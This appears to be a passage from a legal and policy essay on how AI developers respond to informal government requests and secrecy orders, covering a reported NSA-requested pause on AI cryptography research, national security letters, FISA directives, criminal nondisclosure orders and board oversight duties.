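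The clearance requirement that the NSA was considering was part of a wider set of proposed lasting rules. According to Geo News, the agency had shared with the companies proposals that would also limit how far commercial users could probe encryption for flaws and give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking findings. It was unclear who would enforce the rules or how widely they would apply. Reuters judged that, if the government imposed them, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption software.

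The clearance proposal would affect foreign researchers most, because normally only US citizens qualify. The companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions or limit the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify work by some non-American cryptographers, who would then be forbidden to read it.

Officials' power to classify a laboratory's research depends partly on what the company agrees to. They normally can't classify a finding that the laboratory makes independently. But if the laboratory moves the same research into a small team that takes direction from the NSA, the agency has a better argument that the team is producing its results for the government. A company that accepts such an arrangement informally, without settling who controls the results, could therefore give officials a new power to classify them. Its lawyers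 should raise this before anyone joins the team, and its foreign researchers should be told of the risk while they can still object.

Giving the NSA a first look at findings raises a different concern, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It might help repair a weakness, or keep the weakness secret and exploit it. Soghoian told Reuters that you never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. A company could reduce the risk by agreeing to share findings only if it stays free to warn the makers of affected products after a fixed period.

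American cryptographers faced a similar proposal in 1981. A study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. George Davida, whose cipher device had been the subject of the 1978 secrecy order, sat on the group and dissented. That plan was at least public, so researchers could read and debate its terms.

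### The joint statement of December 5

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, had promptly reported them to the government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop customers and their own staff from using the models to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

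The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines." Withholding the methods protects the public, but the case for withholding the dates is weaker. Precise dates might help a rival estimate how hard the weaknesses were to find, but they would also let outsiders work out how long the government and the companies had known before the NSA's public warning on December 2, and whether the discoveries came before or after the request to pause.

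The statement omits that request, the pause, the small team, and the proposed clearances and first look. The companies defended their research in the present tense, writing that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release because early discovery "gives defenders time to act." Someone who read only the statement would probably have concluded that the research was continuing under tighter security. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Readers who knew about the pause could take the citation as a mild protest against it.

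By then the omission could hardly have kept the request secret, because the New York Times had reported it two days earlier. When Reuters asked about the pause, OpenAI referred it to the joint statement. This shows how a company can publish a detailed account of a government matter and leave out the demand itself, though it doesn't show that anyone gave a false answer.

### Unpublished reviews of unreleased models

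The NSA's involvement extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime." He did not name the companies or the models that the administration had rejected or pulled back, and he did not give the legal basis.

The Trump administration describes its testing program as voluntary, and no US statute in force requires a general license to release an AI model. An official who "rejects" a model is therefore either using another power, such as export controls, or telling the company that the government would prefer it to wait. To the company, that preference can feel much like an order. Axios reported that before GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. According to The Information,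 Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

There is a reasonable case for the NSA doing this work. VandeHei argues that it is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the strongest models for these dangers, and a company may prefer to hear about a flaw privately before release. But if the results stay unpublished, outsiders cannot compare how officials treated two competitors, or tell whether a delay came from a real flaw or a political dispute. Even the company's safety team may not learn that the NSA found a problem.

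### How telegraph and telephone companies handled requests

American communications companies have cooperated informally with the government several times since the Second World War, and the results are well documented.

The longest program was Operation Shamrock. In August 1945, Army intelligence officers asked the three main international telegraph companies, Western Union, RCA and ITT, for copies of messages entering and leaving the country. ITT refused at first. It gave in after Western Union had agreed and the officers suggested that ITT would not want to be the only company failing to cooperate, according to an Army memorandum quoted in James Bamford's history of the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace* (1982).

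The companies' lawyers worried that the arrangement was illegal. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured executives that they would face no prosecution while the Truman administration was in office. The companies obtained another assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for one again. The NSA took over the program in 1952, and by its last years analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, found that the NSA never told the companies it was analyzing and distributing Americans' telegrams. The companies apparently never asked for an assurance that the NSA was using only foreign targets' telegrams. Only a few executives and the employees who handed over the messages knew about the arrangement. The program ended in May 1975, during the committee's investigation.

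The FBI's exigent letters were less secret but just as loosely controlled. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, three telephone companies placed employees inside an FBI office so that agents could get calling records quickly. Agents gave them letters citing an emergency and usually promising a later subpoena. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2010 that the FBI had issued 722 such letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. An earlier report, in 2007, had counted 739 letters. Many of the cases were not emergencies, and often nobody had asked for a subpoena.

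The Inspector General also found that agents had obtained information on more than 3,500 phone numbers without even a letter. They asked by email, by phone, in person and on sticky notes. The FBI later issued 11 improper national security letters to cover records it already had. The telephone company employees sat beside the agents every day, so they saw as routine a request that a lawyer at headquarters would have found odd.

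In the third case, the NSA began collecting Americans' communications without warrants in October 2001, with help from telephone companies. Qwest reportedly refused to take part. The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, and the following month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired technician, supplied internal documents. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the suit, holding that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged surveillance was lawful.

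Congress gave the companies immunity through the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified, among other things, that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that the companies received such letters at regular intervals. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the main part of the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

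An AI developer should not count on similar help. The immunity covered a particular program between September 2001 and January 2007, and the companies spent more than two years in litigation before they got it. But the written requests they had received proved valuable. Before 2001, the wiretap statute already protected companies that held a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or another authorized official, so they had good reason to insist on one of those documents from the start.

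The comparison with the cryptography pause is limited because the communications companies handed over messages and records that federal law protected, and an official's request could not excuse a violation. A laboratory that stops its own research does not normally break any such law. The legal risk would rise if the NSA asked the laboratory which customers had used a model to look for flaws in encryption. Federal law on stored communications probably covers many chatbot conversations, and a company that volunteered them without legal process or a real emergency would be in much the same position as the telephone companies.

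### The law on government pressure

The First Amendment limits how far officials can pressure a private company to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban books and argued that it was only giving advice. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

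The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a constitutional violation. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it with government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

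*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Court decided a few weeks later, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about the pandemic and elections. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown enough of a link between their injury and the officials' conduct. The platforms had their own reasons and rules for removing posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't show that future removals would result from official pressure. The Court did not decide whether the pressure had been lawful.

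These cases would give a company limited help in the cryptography episode. The First Amendment clearly covers publishing a research paper, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects encryption source code. It's less clear that running a model to search for weaknesses counts as speech. The NSA also has no general authority to regulate AI companies, and no public account describes a threat from it. A company could point to the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 as evidence of what may follow a refusal, but it would need to connect that order to the NSA's request. Altman's public statement that the government was right to decide would not help its argument.

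The companies are best placed to sue, but they have chosen to cooperate. An outside cryptographer who wanted access to the findings would have trouble establishing standing under *Murthy*, because the laboratories had their own safety reasons for keeping them secret. Even a successful suit would only stop officials from coercing the company. The company could continue the pause voluntarily, and it would have no new duty to tell its staff about the request.

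### A procedure for informal requests

Courts rarely intervene in informal requests, so the company has to supply most of the controls itself. It should first ask the official to put the request and its legal basis in writing. If the official would rather not, the company can send a short note, such as: "You asked us on Tuesday to stop testing unreleased models on deployed encryption. We understand that this is voluntary. We will pause new tests for 30 days. Please tell us if we have misunderstood." If the official doesn't correct the note, the company at least has a record, made at the time, of what it believed it was agreeing to. It should send the note through whatever secure channel the agency uses and leave out technical details.

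One named executive should then decide. It should not be someone who sells to the agency or works beside its officials every day, since the exigent letters show how easily people in that position start treating requests as routine. The executive needs advice from a lawyer and from someone who understands the affected research, and a deputy who can act when the executive is away.

The company should log every request, including those it refuses. For a cryptography pause, an imaginary log entry might look like this:

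| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and how | A named NSA official, by phone, October 6 |
| What the official wanted | No use of unreleased models to look for flaws in deployed encryption |
| Legal basis | None given; the official confirmed that the request was voluntary |
| Secrecy | The official asked the company not to name the agency, but cited no order or classification |
| Decision and reason | The general counsel agreed, to allow time for repairs |
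| What continues | Safety tests that the company needs before it releases a model |
| End date | November 5, unless the general counsel renews the pause in writing |
| Who knows | The eight people on the access list, and the affected research team from October 7 |

The end date matters because informal arrangements tend to continue by default. Shamrock ran for three decades, and for most of that time nobody at the companies had to decide whether to renew it. With a 30-day limit, someone has to ask the agency what it has done with the time and whether it still needs the pause. If the official can't give a reason for an extension, the work resumes.

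The company should decide what to tell affected staff on the day it agrees to the request. In most cases it can tell them which work must stop, that the government asked for the pause, that the company agreed voluntarily, when the pause ends and whom to ask. They don't need the technical findings behind the request. If the official has a good reason for withholding the agency's name, managers can leave it out, but they shouldn't invent another explanation, because researchers who later read the real one in a newspaper will have less reason to believe the next instruction.

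### Whether formality turns a request into an order

An executive might object that this paperwork would provoke the government. An official who is questioned may use a binding power instead, leaving the company with less freedom than if it had quietly agreed. The events of June 2026 lend this objection some support. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) recounts that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to delay its new models and the company had declined. The export controls followed within days of the release. Uren advised the company to "just say yes!" when officials ask it to reassess its safeguards.

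But Anthropic reportedly refused, and refusing is different from asking for a request in writing. A company can agree at once and still send the note, and most officials will find a polite confirmation easier to accept than an argument. The note also helps the official, because a clear written account of what the company will do is more reliable than two people's memories of a phone call.

An order would not always be worse for the company than a request, because it would have to rest on some legal authority, which the company could challenge in court. In the cryptography case, it isn't obvious which power the NSA could have used, since neither patent secrecy orders nor export rules generally forbid Americans in the United States to do research. The more serious danger is that another agency might retaliate with a power over something else, such as the company's models or contracts. A written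 record would help the company prove in court that the retaliation was linked to its refusal.

Formality has a drawback if the official replies with a classified letter. Only people with security clearance could then read it, and the company might find it harder to explain to its staff a request it had been free to discuss. The company can reduce this risk by asking for an unclassified statement of what the government wants it to do, with any sensitive reasons in a separate document.

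In an emergency where an hour matters, a company may also sensibly act on a phone call. It should then insist on receiving the paperwork within a couple of working days. The Commerce Department's rules require the same of the department when it imposes a license requirement orally. If the paperwork doesn't arrive, the company should treat its agreement as ended. The telephone companies that accepted exigent letters could have stopped most of the abuse by refusing new requests until the FBI delivered the subpoenas it had promised for the old ones.

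## Following and challenging an order not to disclose

A company under a nondisclosure order loses most of the freedom it would have to disclose an informal request. But the law behind the order also limits it by specifying who inside the company may be told and how a judge can review the nondisclosure requirement. National security letters (NSLs) have the most detailed rules of this kind because recipients have been challenging them in court since 2004.

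### What a national security letter can demand

Five federal statutes authorize NSLs, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal history *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2015). Four of them mainly concern financial and credit records. The fifth, 18 U.S.C. 2709 (*Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*), covers communications companies. It lets a senior FBI official demand records about a specific person, entity, phone number or account. The official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI may not investigate an American solely for activities that the First Amendment protects.

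An NSL doesn't cover the content of communications, so the FBI can't use one to obtain a user's prompts or a chatbot's answers. It is less clear which other records the FBI can obtain. One part of the statute mentions "electronic communication transactional records," which could cover a great deal of account activity. The part that sets out what the FBI may request lists only the customer's name, address, length of service and telephone toll billing records. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the shorter list is complete. In letters that Twitter published in 2017, the FBI still asked for the broader category, and Twitter said it had supplied much less. A developer's lawyers should therefore compare each item in the letter with the statutory list before anyone searches for records.

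Nor does a letter automatically impose silence. A senior official has to certify that, without a ban on disclosure, one of four harms may result:

- danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to someone's life or physical safety

The letter must also notify the recipient of its right to have a court review the demand and the secrecy requirement. If the certification or the notice is missing, the statute does not forbid disclosure. The FBI rarely leaves them out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has represented companies challenging NSLs, cites an estimate that 97 percent of letters come with a nondisclosure order.

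### Who may know

The ban forbids the company and its officers, employees and agents to tell "any person" that the FBI has sought or obtained the records. The statute allows the company to tell only people who need to know in order to comply, a lawyer from whom it wants advice about the letter, and anyone else the FBI permits.

Anyone who learns of the letter in one of these ways must also keep it secret, and the person who tells them must inform them of that duty. The FBI can also ask the company to identify the people it has told or plans to tell, except the lawyer. Congress added these rules in stages. Until 2006 the statute forbade disclosure to anyone and did not mention lawyers, so recipients were unsure whether they could even ask for legal advice.

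Section 2709 has no penalty of its own. Only a court can enforce the demand or the nondisclosure requirement, as Judge Sandra Ikuta explained in *In re National Security Letter* (2022). A company that defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt. A separate criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1510(e), provides up to five years in prison for someone who knowingly violates the nondisclosure requirement in order to obstruct an investigation. EFF wrote in about 2019 that it knew of no recipient who had violated an active order.

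### Whether an AI developer is covered

Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider." The wiretap law defines an electronic communication service as one that gives its users the ability to send or receive electronic communications. That plainly describes an email company, but a chatbot is a harder case because the user is writing to the developer's own system and the message may never reach another person.

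Courts have held that a business does not become a communication provider merely by communicating with its customers online. In 2005, a federal court in New York ruled that the airline JetBlue was not a provider, even though passengers sent it information through its website. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot that only answers questions. The argument weakens once users can hold group chats, share conversations inside the product, or have an AI agent send email for them. Many chatbots now offer some of these features, so developers should expect the FBI to treat them as providers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have arrangements for reporting national security requests, which suggests they expect this too, though a company's reporting practice doesn't determine whether it is legally a provider.

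If a developer falls outside the definition, it can ask a court to set the letter aside as unlawful, which would also end the nondisclosure order. The FBI could still try a grand jury subpoena or another power. Before making this argument, the developer should consider the effect on its users. The federal law that stops communication companies from volunteering customers' messages and records uses the same definition, along with a second one for companies that store or process data for the public. If the developer fell outside both, its users would lose that law's protection against informal requests.

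Even a clear answer would settle only whether the FBI can use an NSL to demand customer records. The FBI can't use one to obtain a model's weights, pause a research project or change a safeguard. If a business uses a developer's model through a cloud company, that company may hold the account records, so the FBI may send the letter there instead, and the developer might never hear of the demand.

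### A letter about one chatbot account

Suppose an FBI field office sends a developer a letter about one chatbot account, identified by an email address. The office wants the account holder's name, address and length of service, and the special agent in charge has certified that disclosure may interfere with a counterterrorism investigation. The specialist who handles legal demands opens the letter and calls an in-house lawyer, and together they start the access list.

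| Person | May the company tell them? | Reason | Can the FBI ask for their name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal demands specialist | Already knows | Received the letter and will send the reply | Yes |
| In-house lawyer | Yes | Gives legal advice about the letter | No |
| Outside lawyer | Yes | Gives legal advice about the letter | No |
| Engineer who extracts the records | Yes | The company can't produce the records without her | Yes |
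| Backup engineer | Only if he takes over the work | Until then, the company can comply without him | Yes, if he takes over |
| Chief executive | Not without FBI permission | The company can comply without him | Yes, if the FBI gives permission |
| Head of safety | Not without FBI permission | The letter does not affect the model or its tests | Yes, if the FBI gives permission |
| Customer support staff | No | They have no part in the reply | Not applicable |
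| Account holder | No | Secrecy from this person is usually the purpose of the order | Not applicable |

The engineer qualifies because she has access to the account database and the company needs her to extract the data, so it has to give her the email address and the list of fields. Telling her about the order is usually part of complying with it, because an engineer who receives an unexplained request for a customer's personal data ought to question it. She might raise it in a channel her whole team reads, or ask customer support to check with the user. For a simple lookup, a work ticket asking for the account's registration details may be enough, and a ticket that doesn't mention the FBI discloses nothing. In either case, she doesn't need a copy of the letter or any guess about what the account holder has done.

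The chief executive's rank alone does not bring him within the exception for people needed to comply. If every colleague counted as part of the company and not as another "person," Congress would have had no reason to write that exception. He might qualify if an existing company rule required his approval before anyone released customer data. A company that wants such a rule should adopt it in advance and for its own reasons, because a rule written on the day the letter arrives would look like a way around the order. It is simpler to give the general counsel standing authority to answer and challenge NSLs. A chief executive who opened the letter himself already knows about it, but he may not tell others.

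The head of safety is a harder case. Suppose her team has separately noticed the account asking about explosives and is about to close it. Closing the account might alert the user, so the lawyer will want to warn her. The company should ask the FBI for permission to tell her, and the agent handling the case has good reason to support the request. Until permission arrives, the lawyer should be careful about telling the team to leave the account alone without explaining why, because an experienced investigator could easily guess the reason. If the team closes the account under its normal rules without knowing about the letter, nobody has disclosed anything.

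Everyone on the list should receive a short written notice of the nondisclosure order and the name of a lawyer to call with questions. The company should keep the lawyers' names on a separate page so that it can give the FBI the other names without theirs. An in-house lawyer who extracts or sends the records may count as someone needed to comply, and the FBI can request the names of such people. The list reveals that the letter exists, so the company has to store the list where other staff can't open it.

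The provider also needs to be careful about how it sends its reply. In its older templates for these letters, the FBI tells the provider not to use routine mail or mention the subject's name in phone calls to the bureau.

### How to challenge the silence

A company can contest the demand for records, the nondisclosure order or both. A court may set the demand aside if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful." Many companies accept the demand and object only to the nondisclosure order, and the procedure is easier for them.

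The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information* (18 U.S.C. 3511) lets the recipient either file its own petition or notify the government that it wants a court to review the nondisclosure order. If notified, the government has 30 days from receiving the notice to apply to a federal court. The notice can be as short as "We received your letter of March 2 and wish to have a court review its nondisclosure requirement." The recipient must stay silent while the court decides.

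The government bears the burden of proof. A senior official has to give the court specific facts indicating that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The judge upholds the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may do so, which appeals courts read as requiring a good reason. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described this standard as some reasonable likelihood of harm, more than a possibility. The judge can also attach conditions, such as an end date or regular reviews.

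The recipient usually can't see the government's best evidence. If the government asks, the judge must read its submissions, which may include classified information, privately and without the company's lawyers. Judge James Bredar of the federal district court in Maryland acknowledged in *In re National Security Letter* (2015) that the recipient was arguing "in the dark" but ruled that it had no right to the classified material. He found that the government had justified the secrecy order. He also called the order's unlimited duration "problematic" and required the government to reconsider the order every 180 days until the Justice Department adopted its own review procedure.

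Companies sometimes win these challenges. The phone company CREDO Mobile challenged the nondisclosure orders on two letters from 2013, and a district judge set both aside because the government had not sufficiently explained the harm. The government appealed and then dropped the appeal.

A company that mainly wants to tell one more person can name that person, explain why they need to know, and ask the FBI for permission. This is cheaper than challenging the whole order. If the FBI refuses, the company can ask the court to allow the disclosure as a condition of the order.

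### The FBI's own reviews

Since February 2016 the FBI has also had to review nondisclosure orders without a request from the recipient, three years after the full investigation begins and again when it closes. If none of the four grounds still applies, the FBI must lift the order and notify the recipient in writing.

These reviews leave gaps. If the FBI keeps the order in place when the investigation closes, its procedures never require it to review the order again. An investigation may stay open for decades after the three-year review, with no other review required until it closes. The FBI need not review an order at all if both review dates had passed before the procedures took effect.

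In the first 20 months, the FBI reviewed 11,874 nondisclosure orders and lifted 760 (6.4 percent), according to figures EFF obtained through a lawsuit. EFF concluded that the procedures were "wholly ineffective" at ending permanent silence. The low rate is concerning, but it doesn't prove that the FBI judged most cases wrongly. The figures don't separate three-year reviews from reviews done when an investigation closes, and the FBI would probably keep most orders while a terrorism investigation is open. A similar rate for closed investigations would be much harder to defend.

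The FBI may lift only part of an order. After the FBI closed the investigation behind a 2011 letter to CREDO, the company could disclose the letter's date and whether it had supplied information, but nothing about the customer. Cloudflare received a broader release for a 2012 letter and could also identify the account. A company that gets notice of a release should read its exact terms and explain them to everyone on the access list, who may otherwise stay silent for years after they are free to speak.

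### How the courts shaped the procedure

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, did much to shape the present rules. He received an NSL in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. At the time, the law gave him no clear way to ask a judge to lift the nondisclosure order. Congress created one in 2006 but told courts to treat a senior official's claim of harm to national security or diplomatic relations as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

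A federal appeals court in New York found that inadequate. Judge Jon Newman wrote in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) that a court can't uphold a nondisclosure requirement on a "conclusory assurance" that harm is likely. The judges borrowed a rule from old film censorship cases, under which officials who want to suppress speech must go to court themselves and prove their case. The government replied that it couldn't start a lawsuit over every letter, and Newman answered with the notice procedure. He suggested giving the recipient ten days to tell the government it objected, the government 30 days to go to court, and the court 60 more days to finish the case. He thought this would burden the government little, because perhaps no more than three recipients had ever challenged the requirement.

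Congress wrote most of this into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The act kept the government's 30 days and let recipients object at any time, but it required judges to rule "expeditiously" without setting a deadline. It removed the rule that made officials' claims conclusive. It also required the FBI's reviews and allowed companies to publish, in broad ranges, the number of letters they receive.

Merrill could not speak fully about his letter until November 2015, more than eleven years after he received it. Its attachment showed that the FBI had sought far more than a name and address, including records of online purchases and the internet addresses of people his customer had been in contact with. While he was silent, nobody outside the case could have disputed the FBI's reading of the statute as covering such records.

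The Ninth Circuit considered the new procedure in two rulings in May 2022. In the first, *In re National Security Letter*, CREDO and Cloudflare argued that the nondisclosure rules violated the First Amendment. The court agreed that the rules restrict speech because of its content and applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but upheld them. Judge Ikuta relied on the required certification, the FBI's reviews and the recipient's right to go to court at any time. The court had first reached this result in 2017, and the 2022 ruling amended that opinion.

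Two weeks later, the Ninth Circuit decided the other case, *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), which concerned a communications company whose name is still secret. In 2011, the FBI sent the company three letters that required silence with no end date. The company complied and did not ask for court review until 2018. It accepted that secrecy was still necessary but wanted a fixed time limit. The district judge read the government's evidence privately and ordered the company to stay silent "unless and until the Government informs it otherwise."

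On appeal, the company argued that the Constitution required the judge to schedule future reviews. The company had been silent for eleven years when the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument, reasoning that the company could ask for another review whenever and as often as it liked. Each time, the government would have to file the case and prove that it still needed the company to stay silent. The court called the burden of asking "de minimis," meaning too small to matter.

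### Whether seeking review really costs little

For a single letter, the court's view of the burden is persuasive. A lawyer can write two sentences to the FBI in a few minutes, and the government has to do most of the work that follows, so a company that wants to speak has a usable way to ask to do so.

Very few recipients of national security letters have challenged their nondisclosure orders in court. By EFF's estimate, the FBI had issued more than 500,000 letters since 2001, and court challenges and FBI reviews together had ended roughly 800 nondisclosure orders by about 2019. The FBI's reviews account for at least 760 of those, so court challenges ended a few dozen at most.

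The Ninth Circuit considered it irrelevant that most recipients of national security letters never seek review. Some evidence suggests that they don't want to speak. EFF found that Google, Facebook and several other technology companies routinely publish the letters once the FBI allows it, whereas banks, credit agencies and internet service providers mostly say nothing even then. A company that stays silent after the FBI lets it speak was probably not deterred by the cost of a challenge.

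But this also shows why an easy procedure does little to limit how long the secrecy lasts. A company gains almost nothing from disclosing one old letter about one customer. The customer has a much stronger interest but can't ask for a review, because he doesn't know the letter exists. The public's interest in knowing how the FBI uses its power is spread across thousands of letters, so no single recipient has much reason to act on it. The court was right that the procedure is fair to a recipient who wants to speak, but it had weaker grounds for expecting the procedure to end unnecessary secrecy, because most recipients have little reason to request a review.

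A developer can largely solve this problem for its own letters by routinely requesting court review. EFF recommends that every recipient demand review of every order, and Apple had adopted that policy by 2017. The FBI has issued roughly 12,000 letters a year, and the government could reasonably object that thousands of court applications would take agents and senior officials away from investigations. A sensible compromise is to wait a year, when the need for secrecy will often have faded, and then request review of any order still in force. The company can ask the judge for an end date or an annual review at the same time. If it receives enough letters to make repeated requests expensive, it should record the hours and legal bills. The unnamed company in the second case offered no such evidence, and the court left open whether a judge might have to schedule reviews in different circumstances.

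### Surveillance orders and Section 702 directives

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 gives the government more intrusive powers than an NSL. Through a traditional FISA order, a special court approves surveillance of one target after finding probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allows the government to target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The court approves the general procedures for up to a year, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send directives to communication companies. Both powers cover the content of communications, so the government could use either to make a developer hand over a user's conversations with a chatbot.

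It is easier to show that a developer is covered by Section 702 than by the NSL statute. Section 702's definition of a provider includes companies that store or process data for the public, and in 2024 Congress extended the definition to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

FISA's secrecy rules are also looser in form, with no list of three groups who may know. The company must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance and keep its records under security procedures that the government approves. In practice the rules are stricter because the papers are normally classified, and the company may need a lawyer and an engineer with clearances before anyone can read them. An order that requires new software, as when Yahoo scanned its users' incoming email in 2015, can involve many more people than a search for one account.

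Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), directives already in force continue until their own expiration dates, and companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits. The court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027.

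A company could argue that a directive it first received after June 12 is invalid, because the transition rules preserve directives that were in effect when the law expired. The government would probably answer that the court's March 2026 approval also survives, along with the power to issue directives under it. A company making this argument should take it to the court rather than refuse to comply. Yahoo tried a similar challenge in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired. The court held that directives issued under the old law were still binding, and the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, a threat the public did not learn of until 2014.

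In late November 2026, Section 702 had still not been renewed. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to pass an extension before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed one without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the extension to the annual defense bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a FISA order for each target once the existing approval runs out. Companies will still have to keep the old directives secret, because classified information stays classified after the surveillance ends.

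### Court orders in criminal cases

Most demands for user data come from ordinary criminal investigations, in which police or prosecutors use a subpoena, warrant or court order. Under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), they can ask a judge to bar the company from telling anyone about the demand. The judge must find reason to believe that notification will endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, result in evidence being destroyed or witnesses intimidated, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. For an NSL, it is enough that harm "may" result. A 2705(b) order also needs a judge's approval before it takes effect.

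The statute has no exceptions for lawyers or for staff who retrieve the records, so a company depends on the wording of each order. Many orders add those exceptions. If one doesn't, the company's lawyer should ask the prosecutor or the judge to clarify it before the company expands the access list beyond the few people who must do the work.

The statute also lets the judge choose how long the order lasts. Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016 after receiving nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, more than two-thirds of which had no end date. The following year, the department adopted a policy of seeking orders of a year or less in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit. A developer's lawyers should record the end date when an order arrives, because the developer may be free to notify the user after that date and anyone else is unlikely to remind it.

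A company can ask the judge to lift or narrow the order, but it shouldn't hold back the records while it waits for an answer. In January 2023, prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for Donald Trump's account and an order not to tell anyone about it. Twitter objected to the order on First Amendment grounds and argued that the court should rule on that objection before Twitter had to hand over any records. The judge refused to delay the warrant, Twitter missed her deadline, and she fined it $350,000 for contempt. An appeals court upheld both the nondisclosure order and the fine.

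## Informing the board of directors

A nondisclosure order binds directors as well as executives. This rarely matters when the FBI wants one customer's account details, since the board has no decision to make about them. It matters much more when the government wants a company to stop a release, loosen a model's safeguards or take on secret military work, because directors are legally responsible for overseeing decisions of that size.

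A company may tell its whole board about an informal request, or about an order like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Classified work is harder to report because the law forbids most directors to see the facts, even though they are legally expected to know about the company's main risks.

### The duty to oversee

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. Delaware's rule on board oversight goes back to Chancellor Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Shareholders in that case tried to hold a health care company's directors personally liable for its legal violations. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure they receive information about whether the company is obeying the law.

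Directors breach their duty if they "utterly fail to implement any reporting or information system or controls," or if they have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) quote this modern test from a 2019 ruling about a fatal listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Several such claims survived early dismissal in the two years after that ruling, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), but claims of this kind remain hard to win.

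In August 2026, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew off an airliner in 2024, although the board had received years of reports about manufacturing violations. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the court saw those reports as a sign that the reporting system worked and treated the board's response as a business decision. Directors are liable only for bad faith, not for carelessness.

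Directors may weigh business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations, as Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the court let a claim proceed because the directors had allegedly allowed unlawful practices to continue for a year and a half while the bank looked for a way to replace the revenue.

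Directors face little risk from a lawsuit if the board has a way to hear about government demands and then makes a debatable decision about one. They are in a weaker position if the board hears nothing because management considers the subject too secret, or if it learns of an unlawful program and lets it run to please a government customer. Slawotsky (2024) goes further and proposes treating risks to US national security as "mission critical," so that directors could be liable for failing to monitor them, but this is not settled law.

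Delaware's corporation statute also gives a director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. But state law can't override the federal rules on classified information, so this right doesn't give an uncleared director access to a classified contract file.

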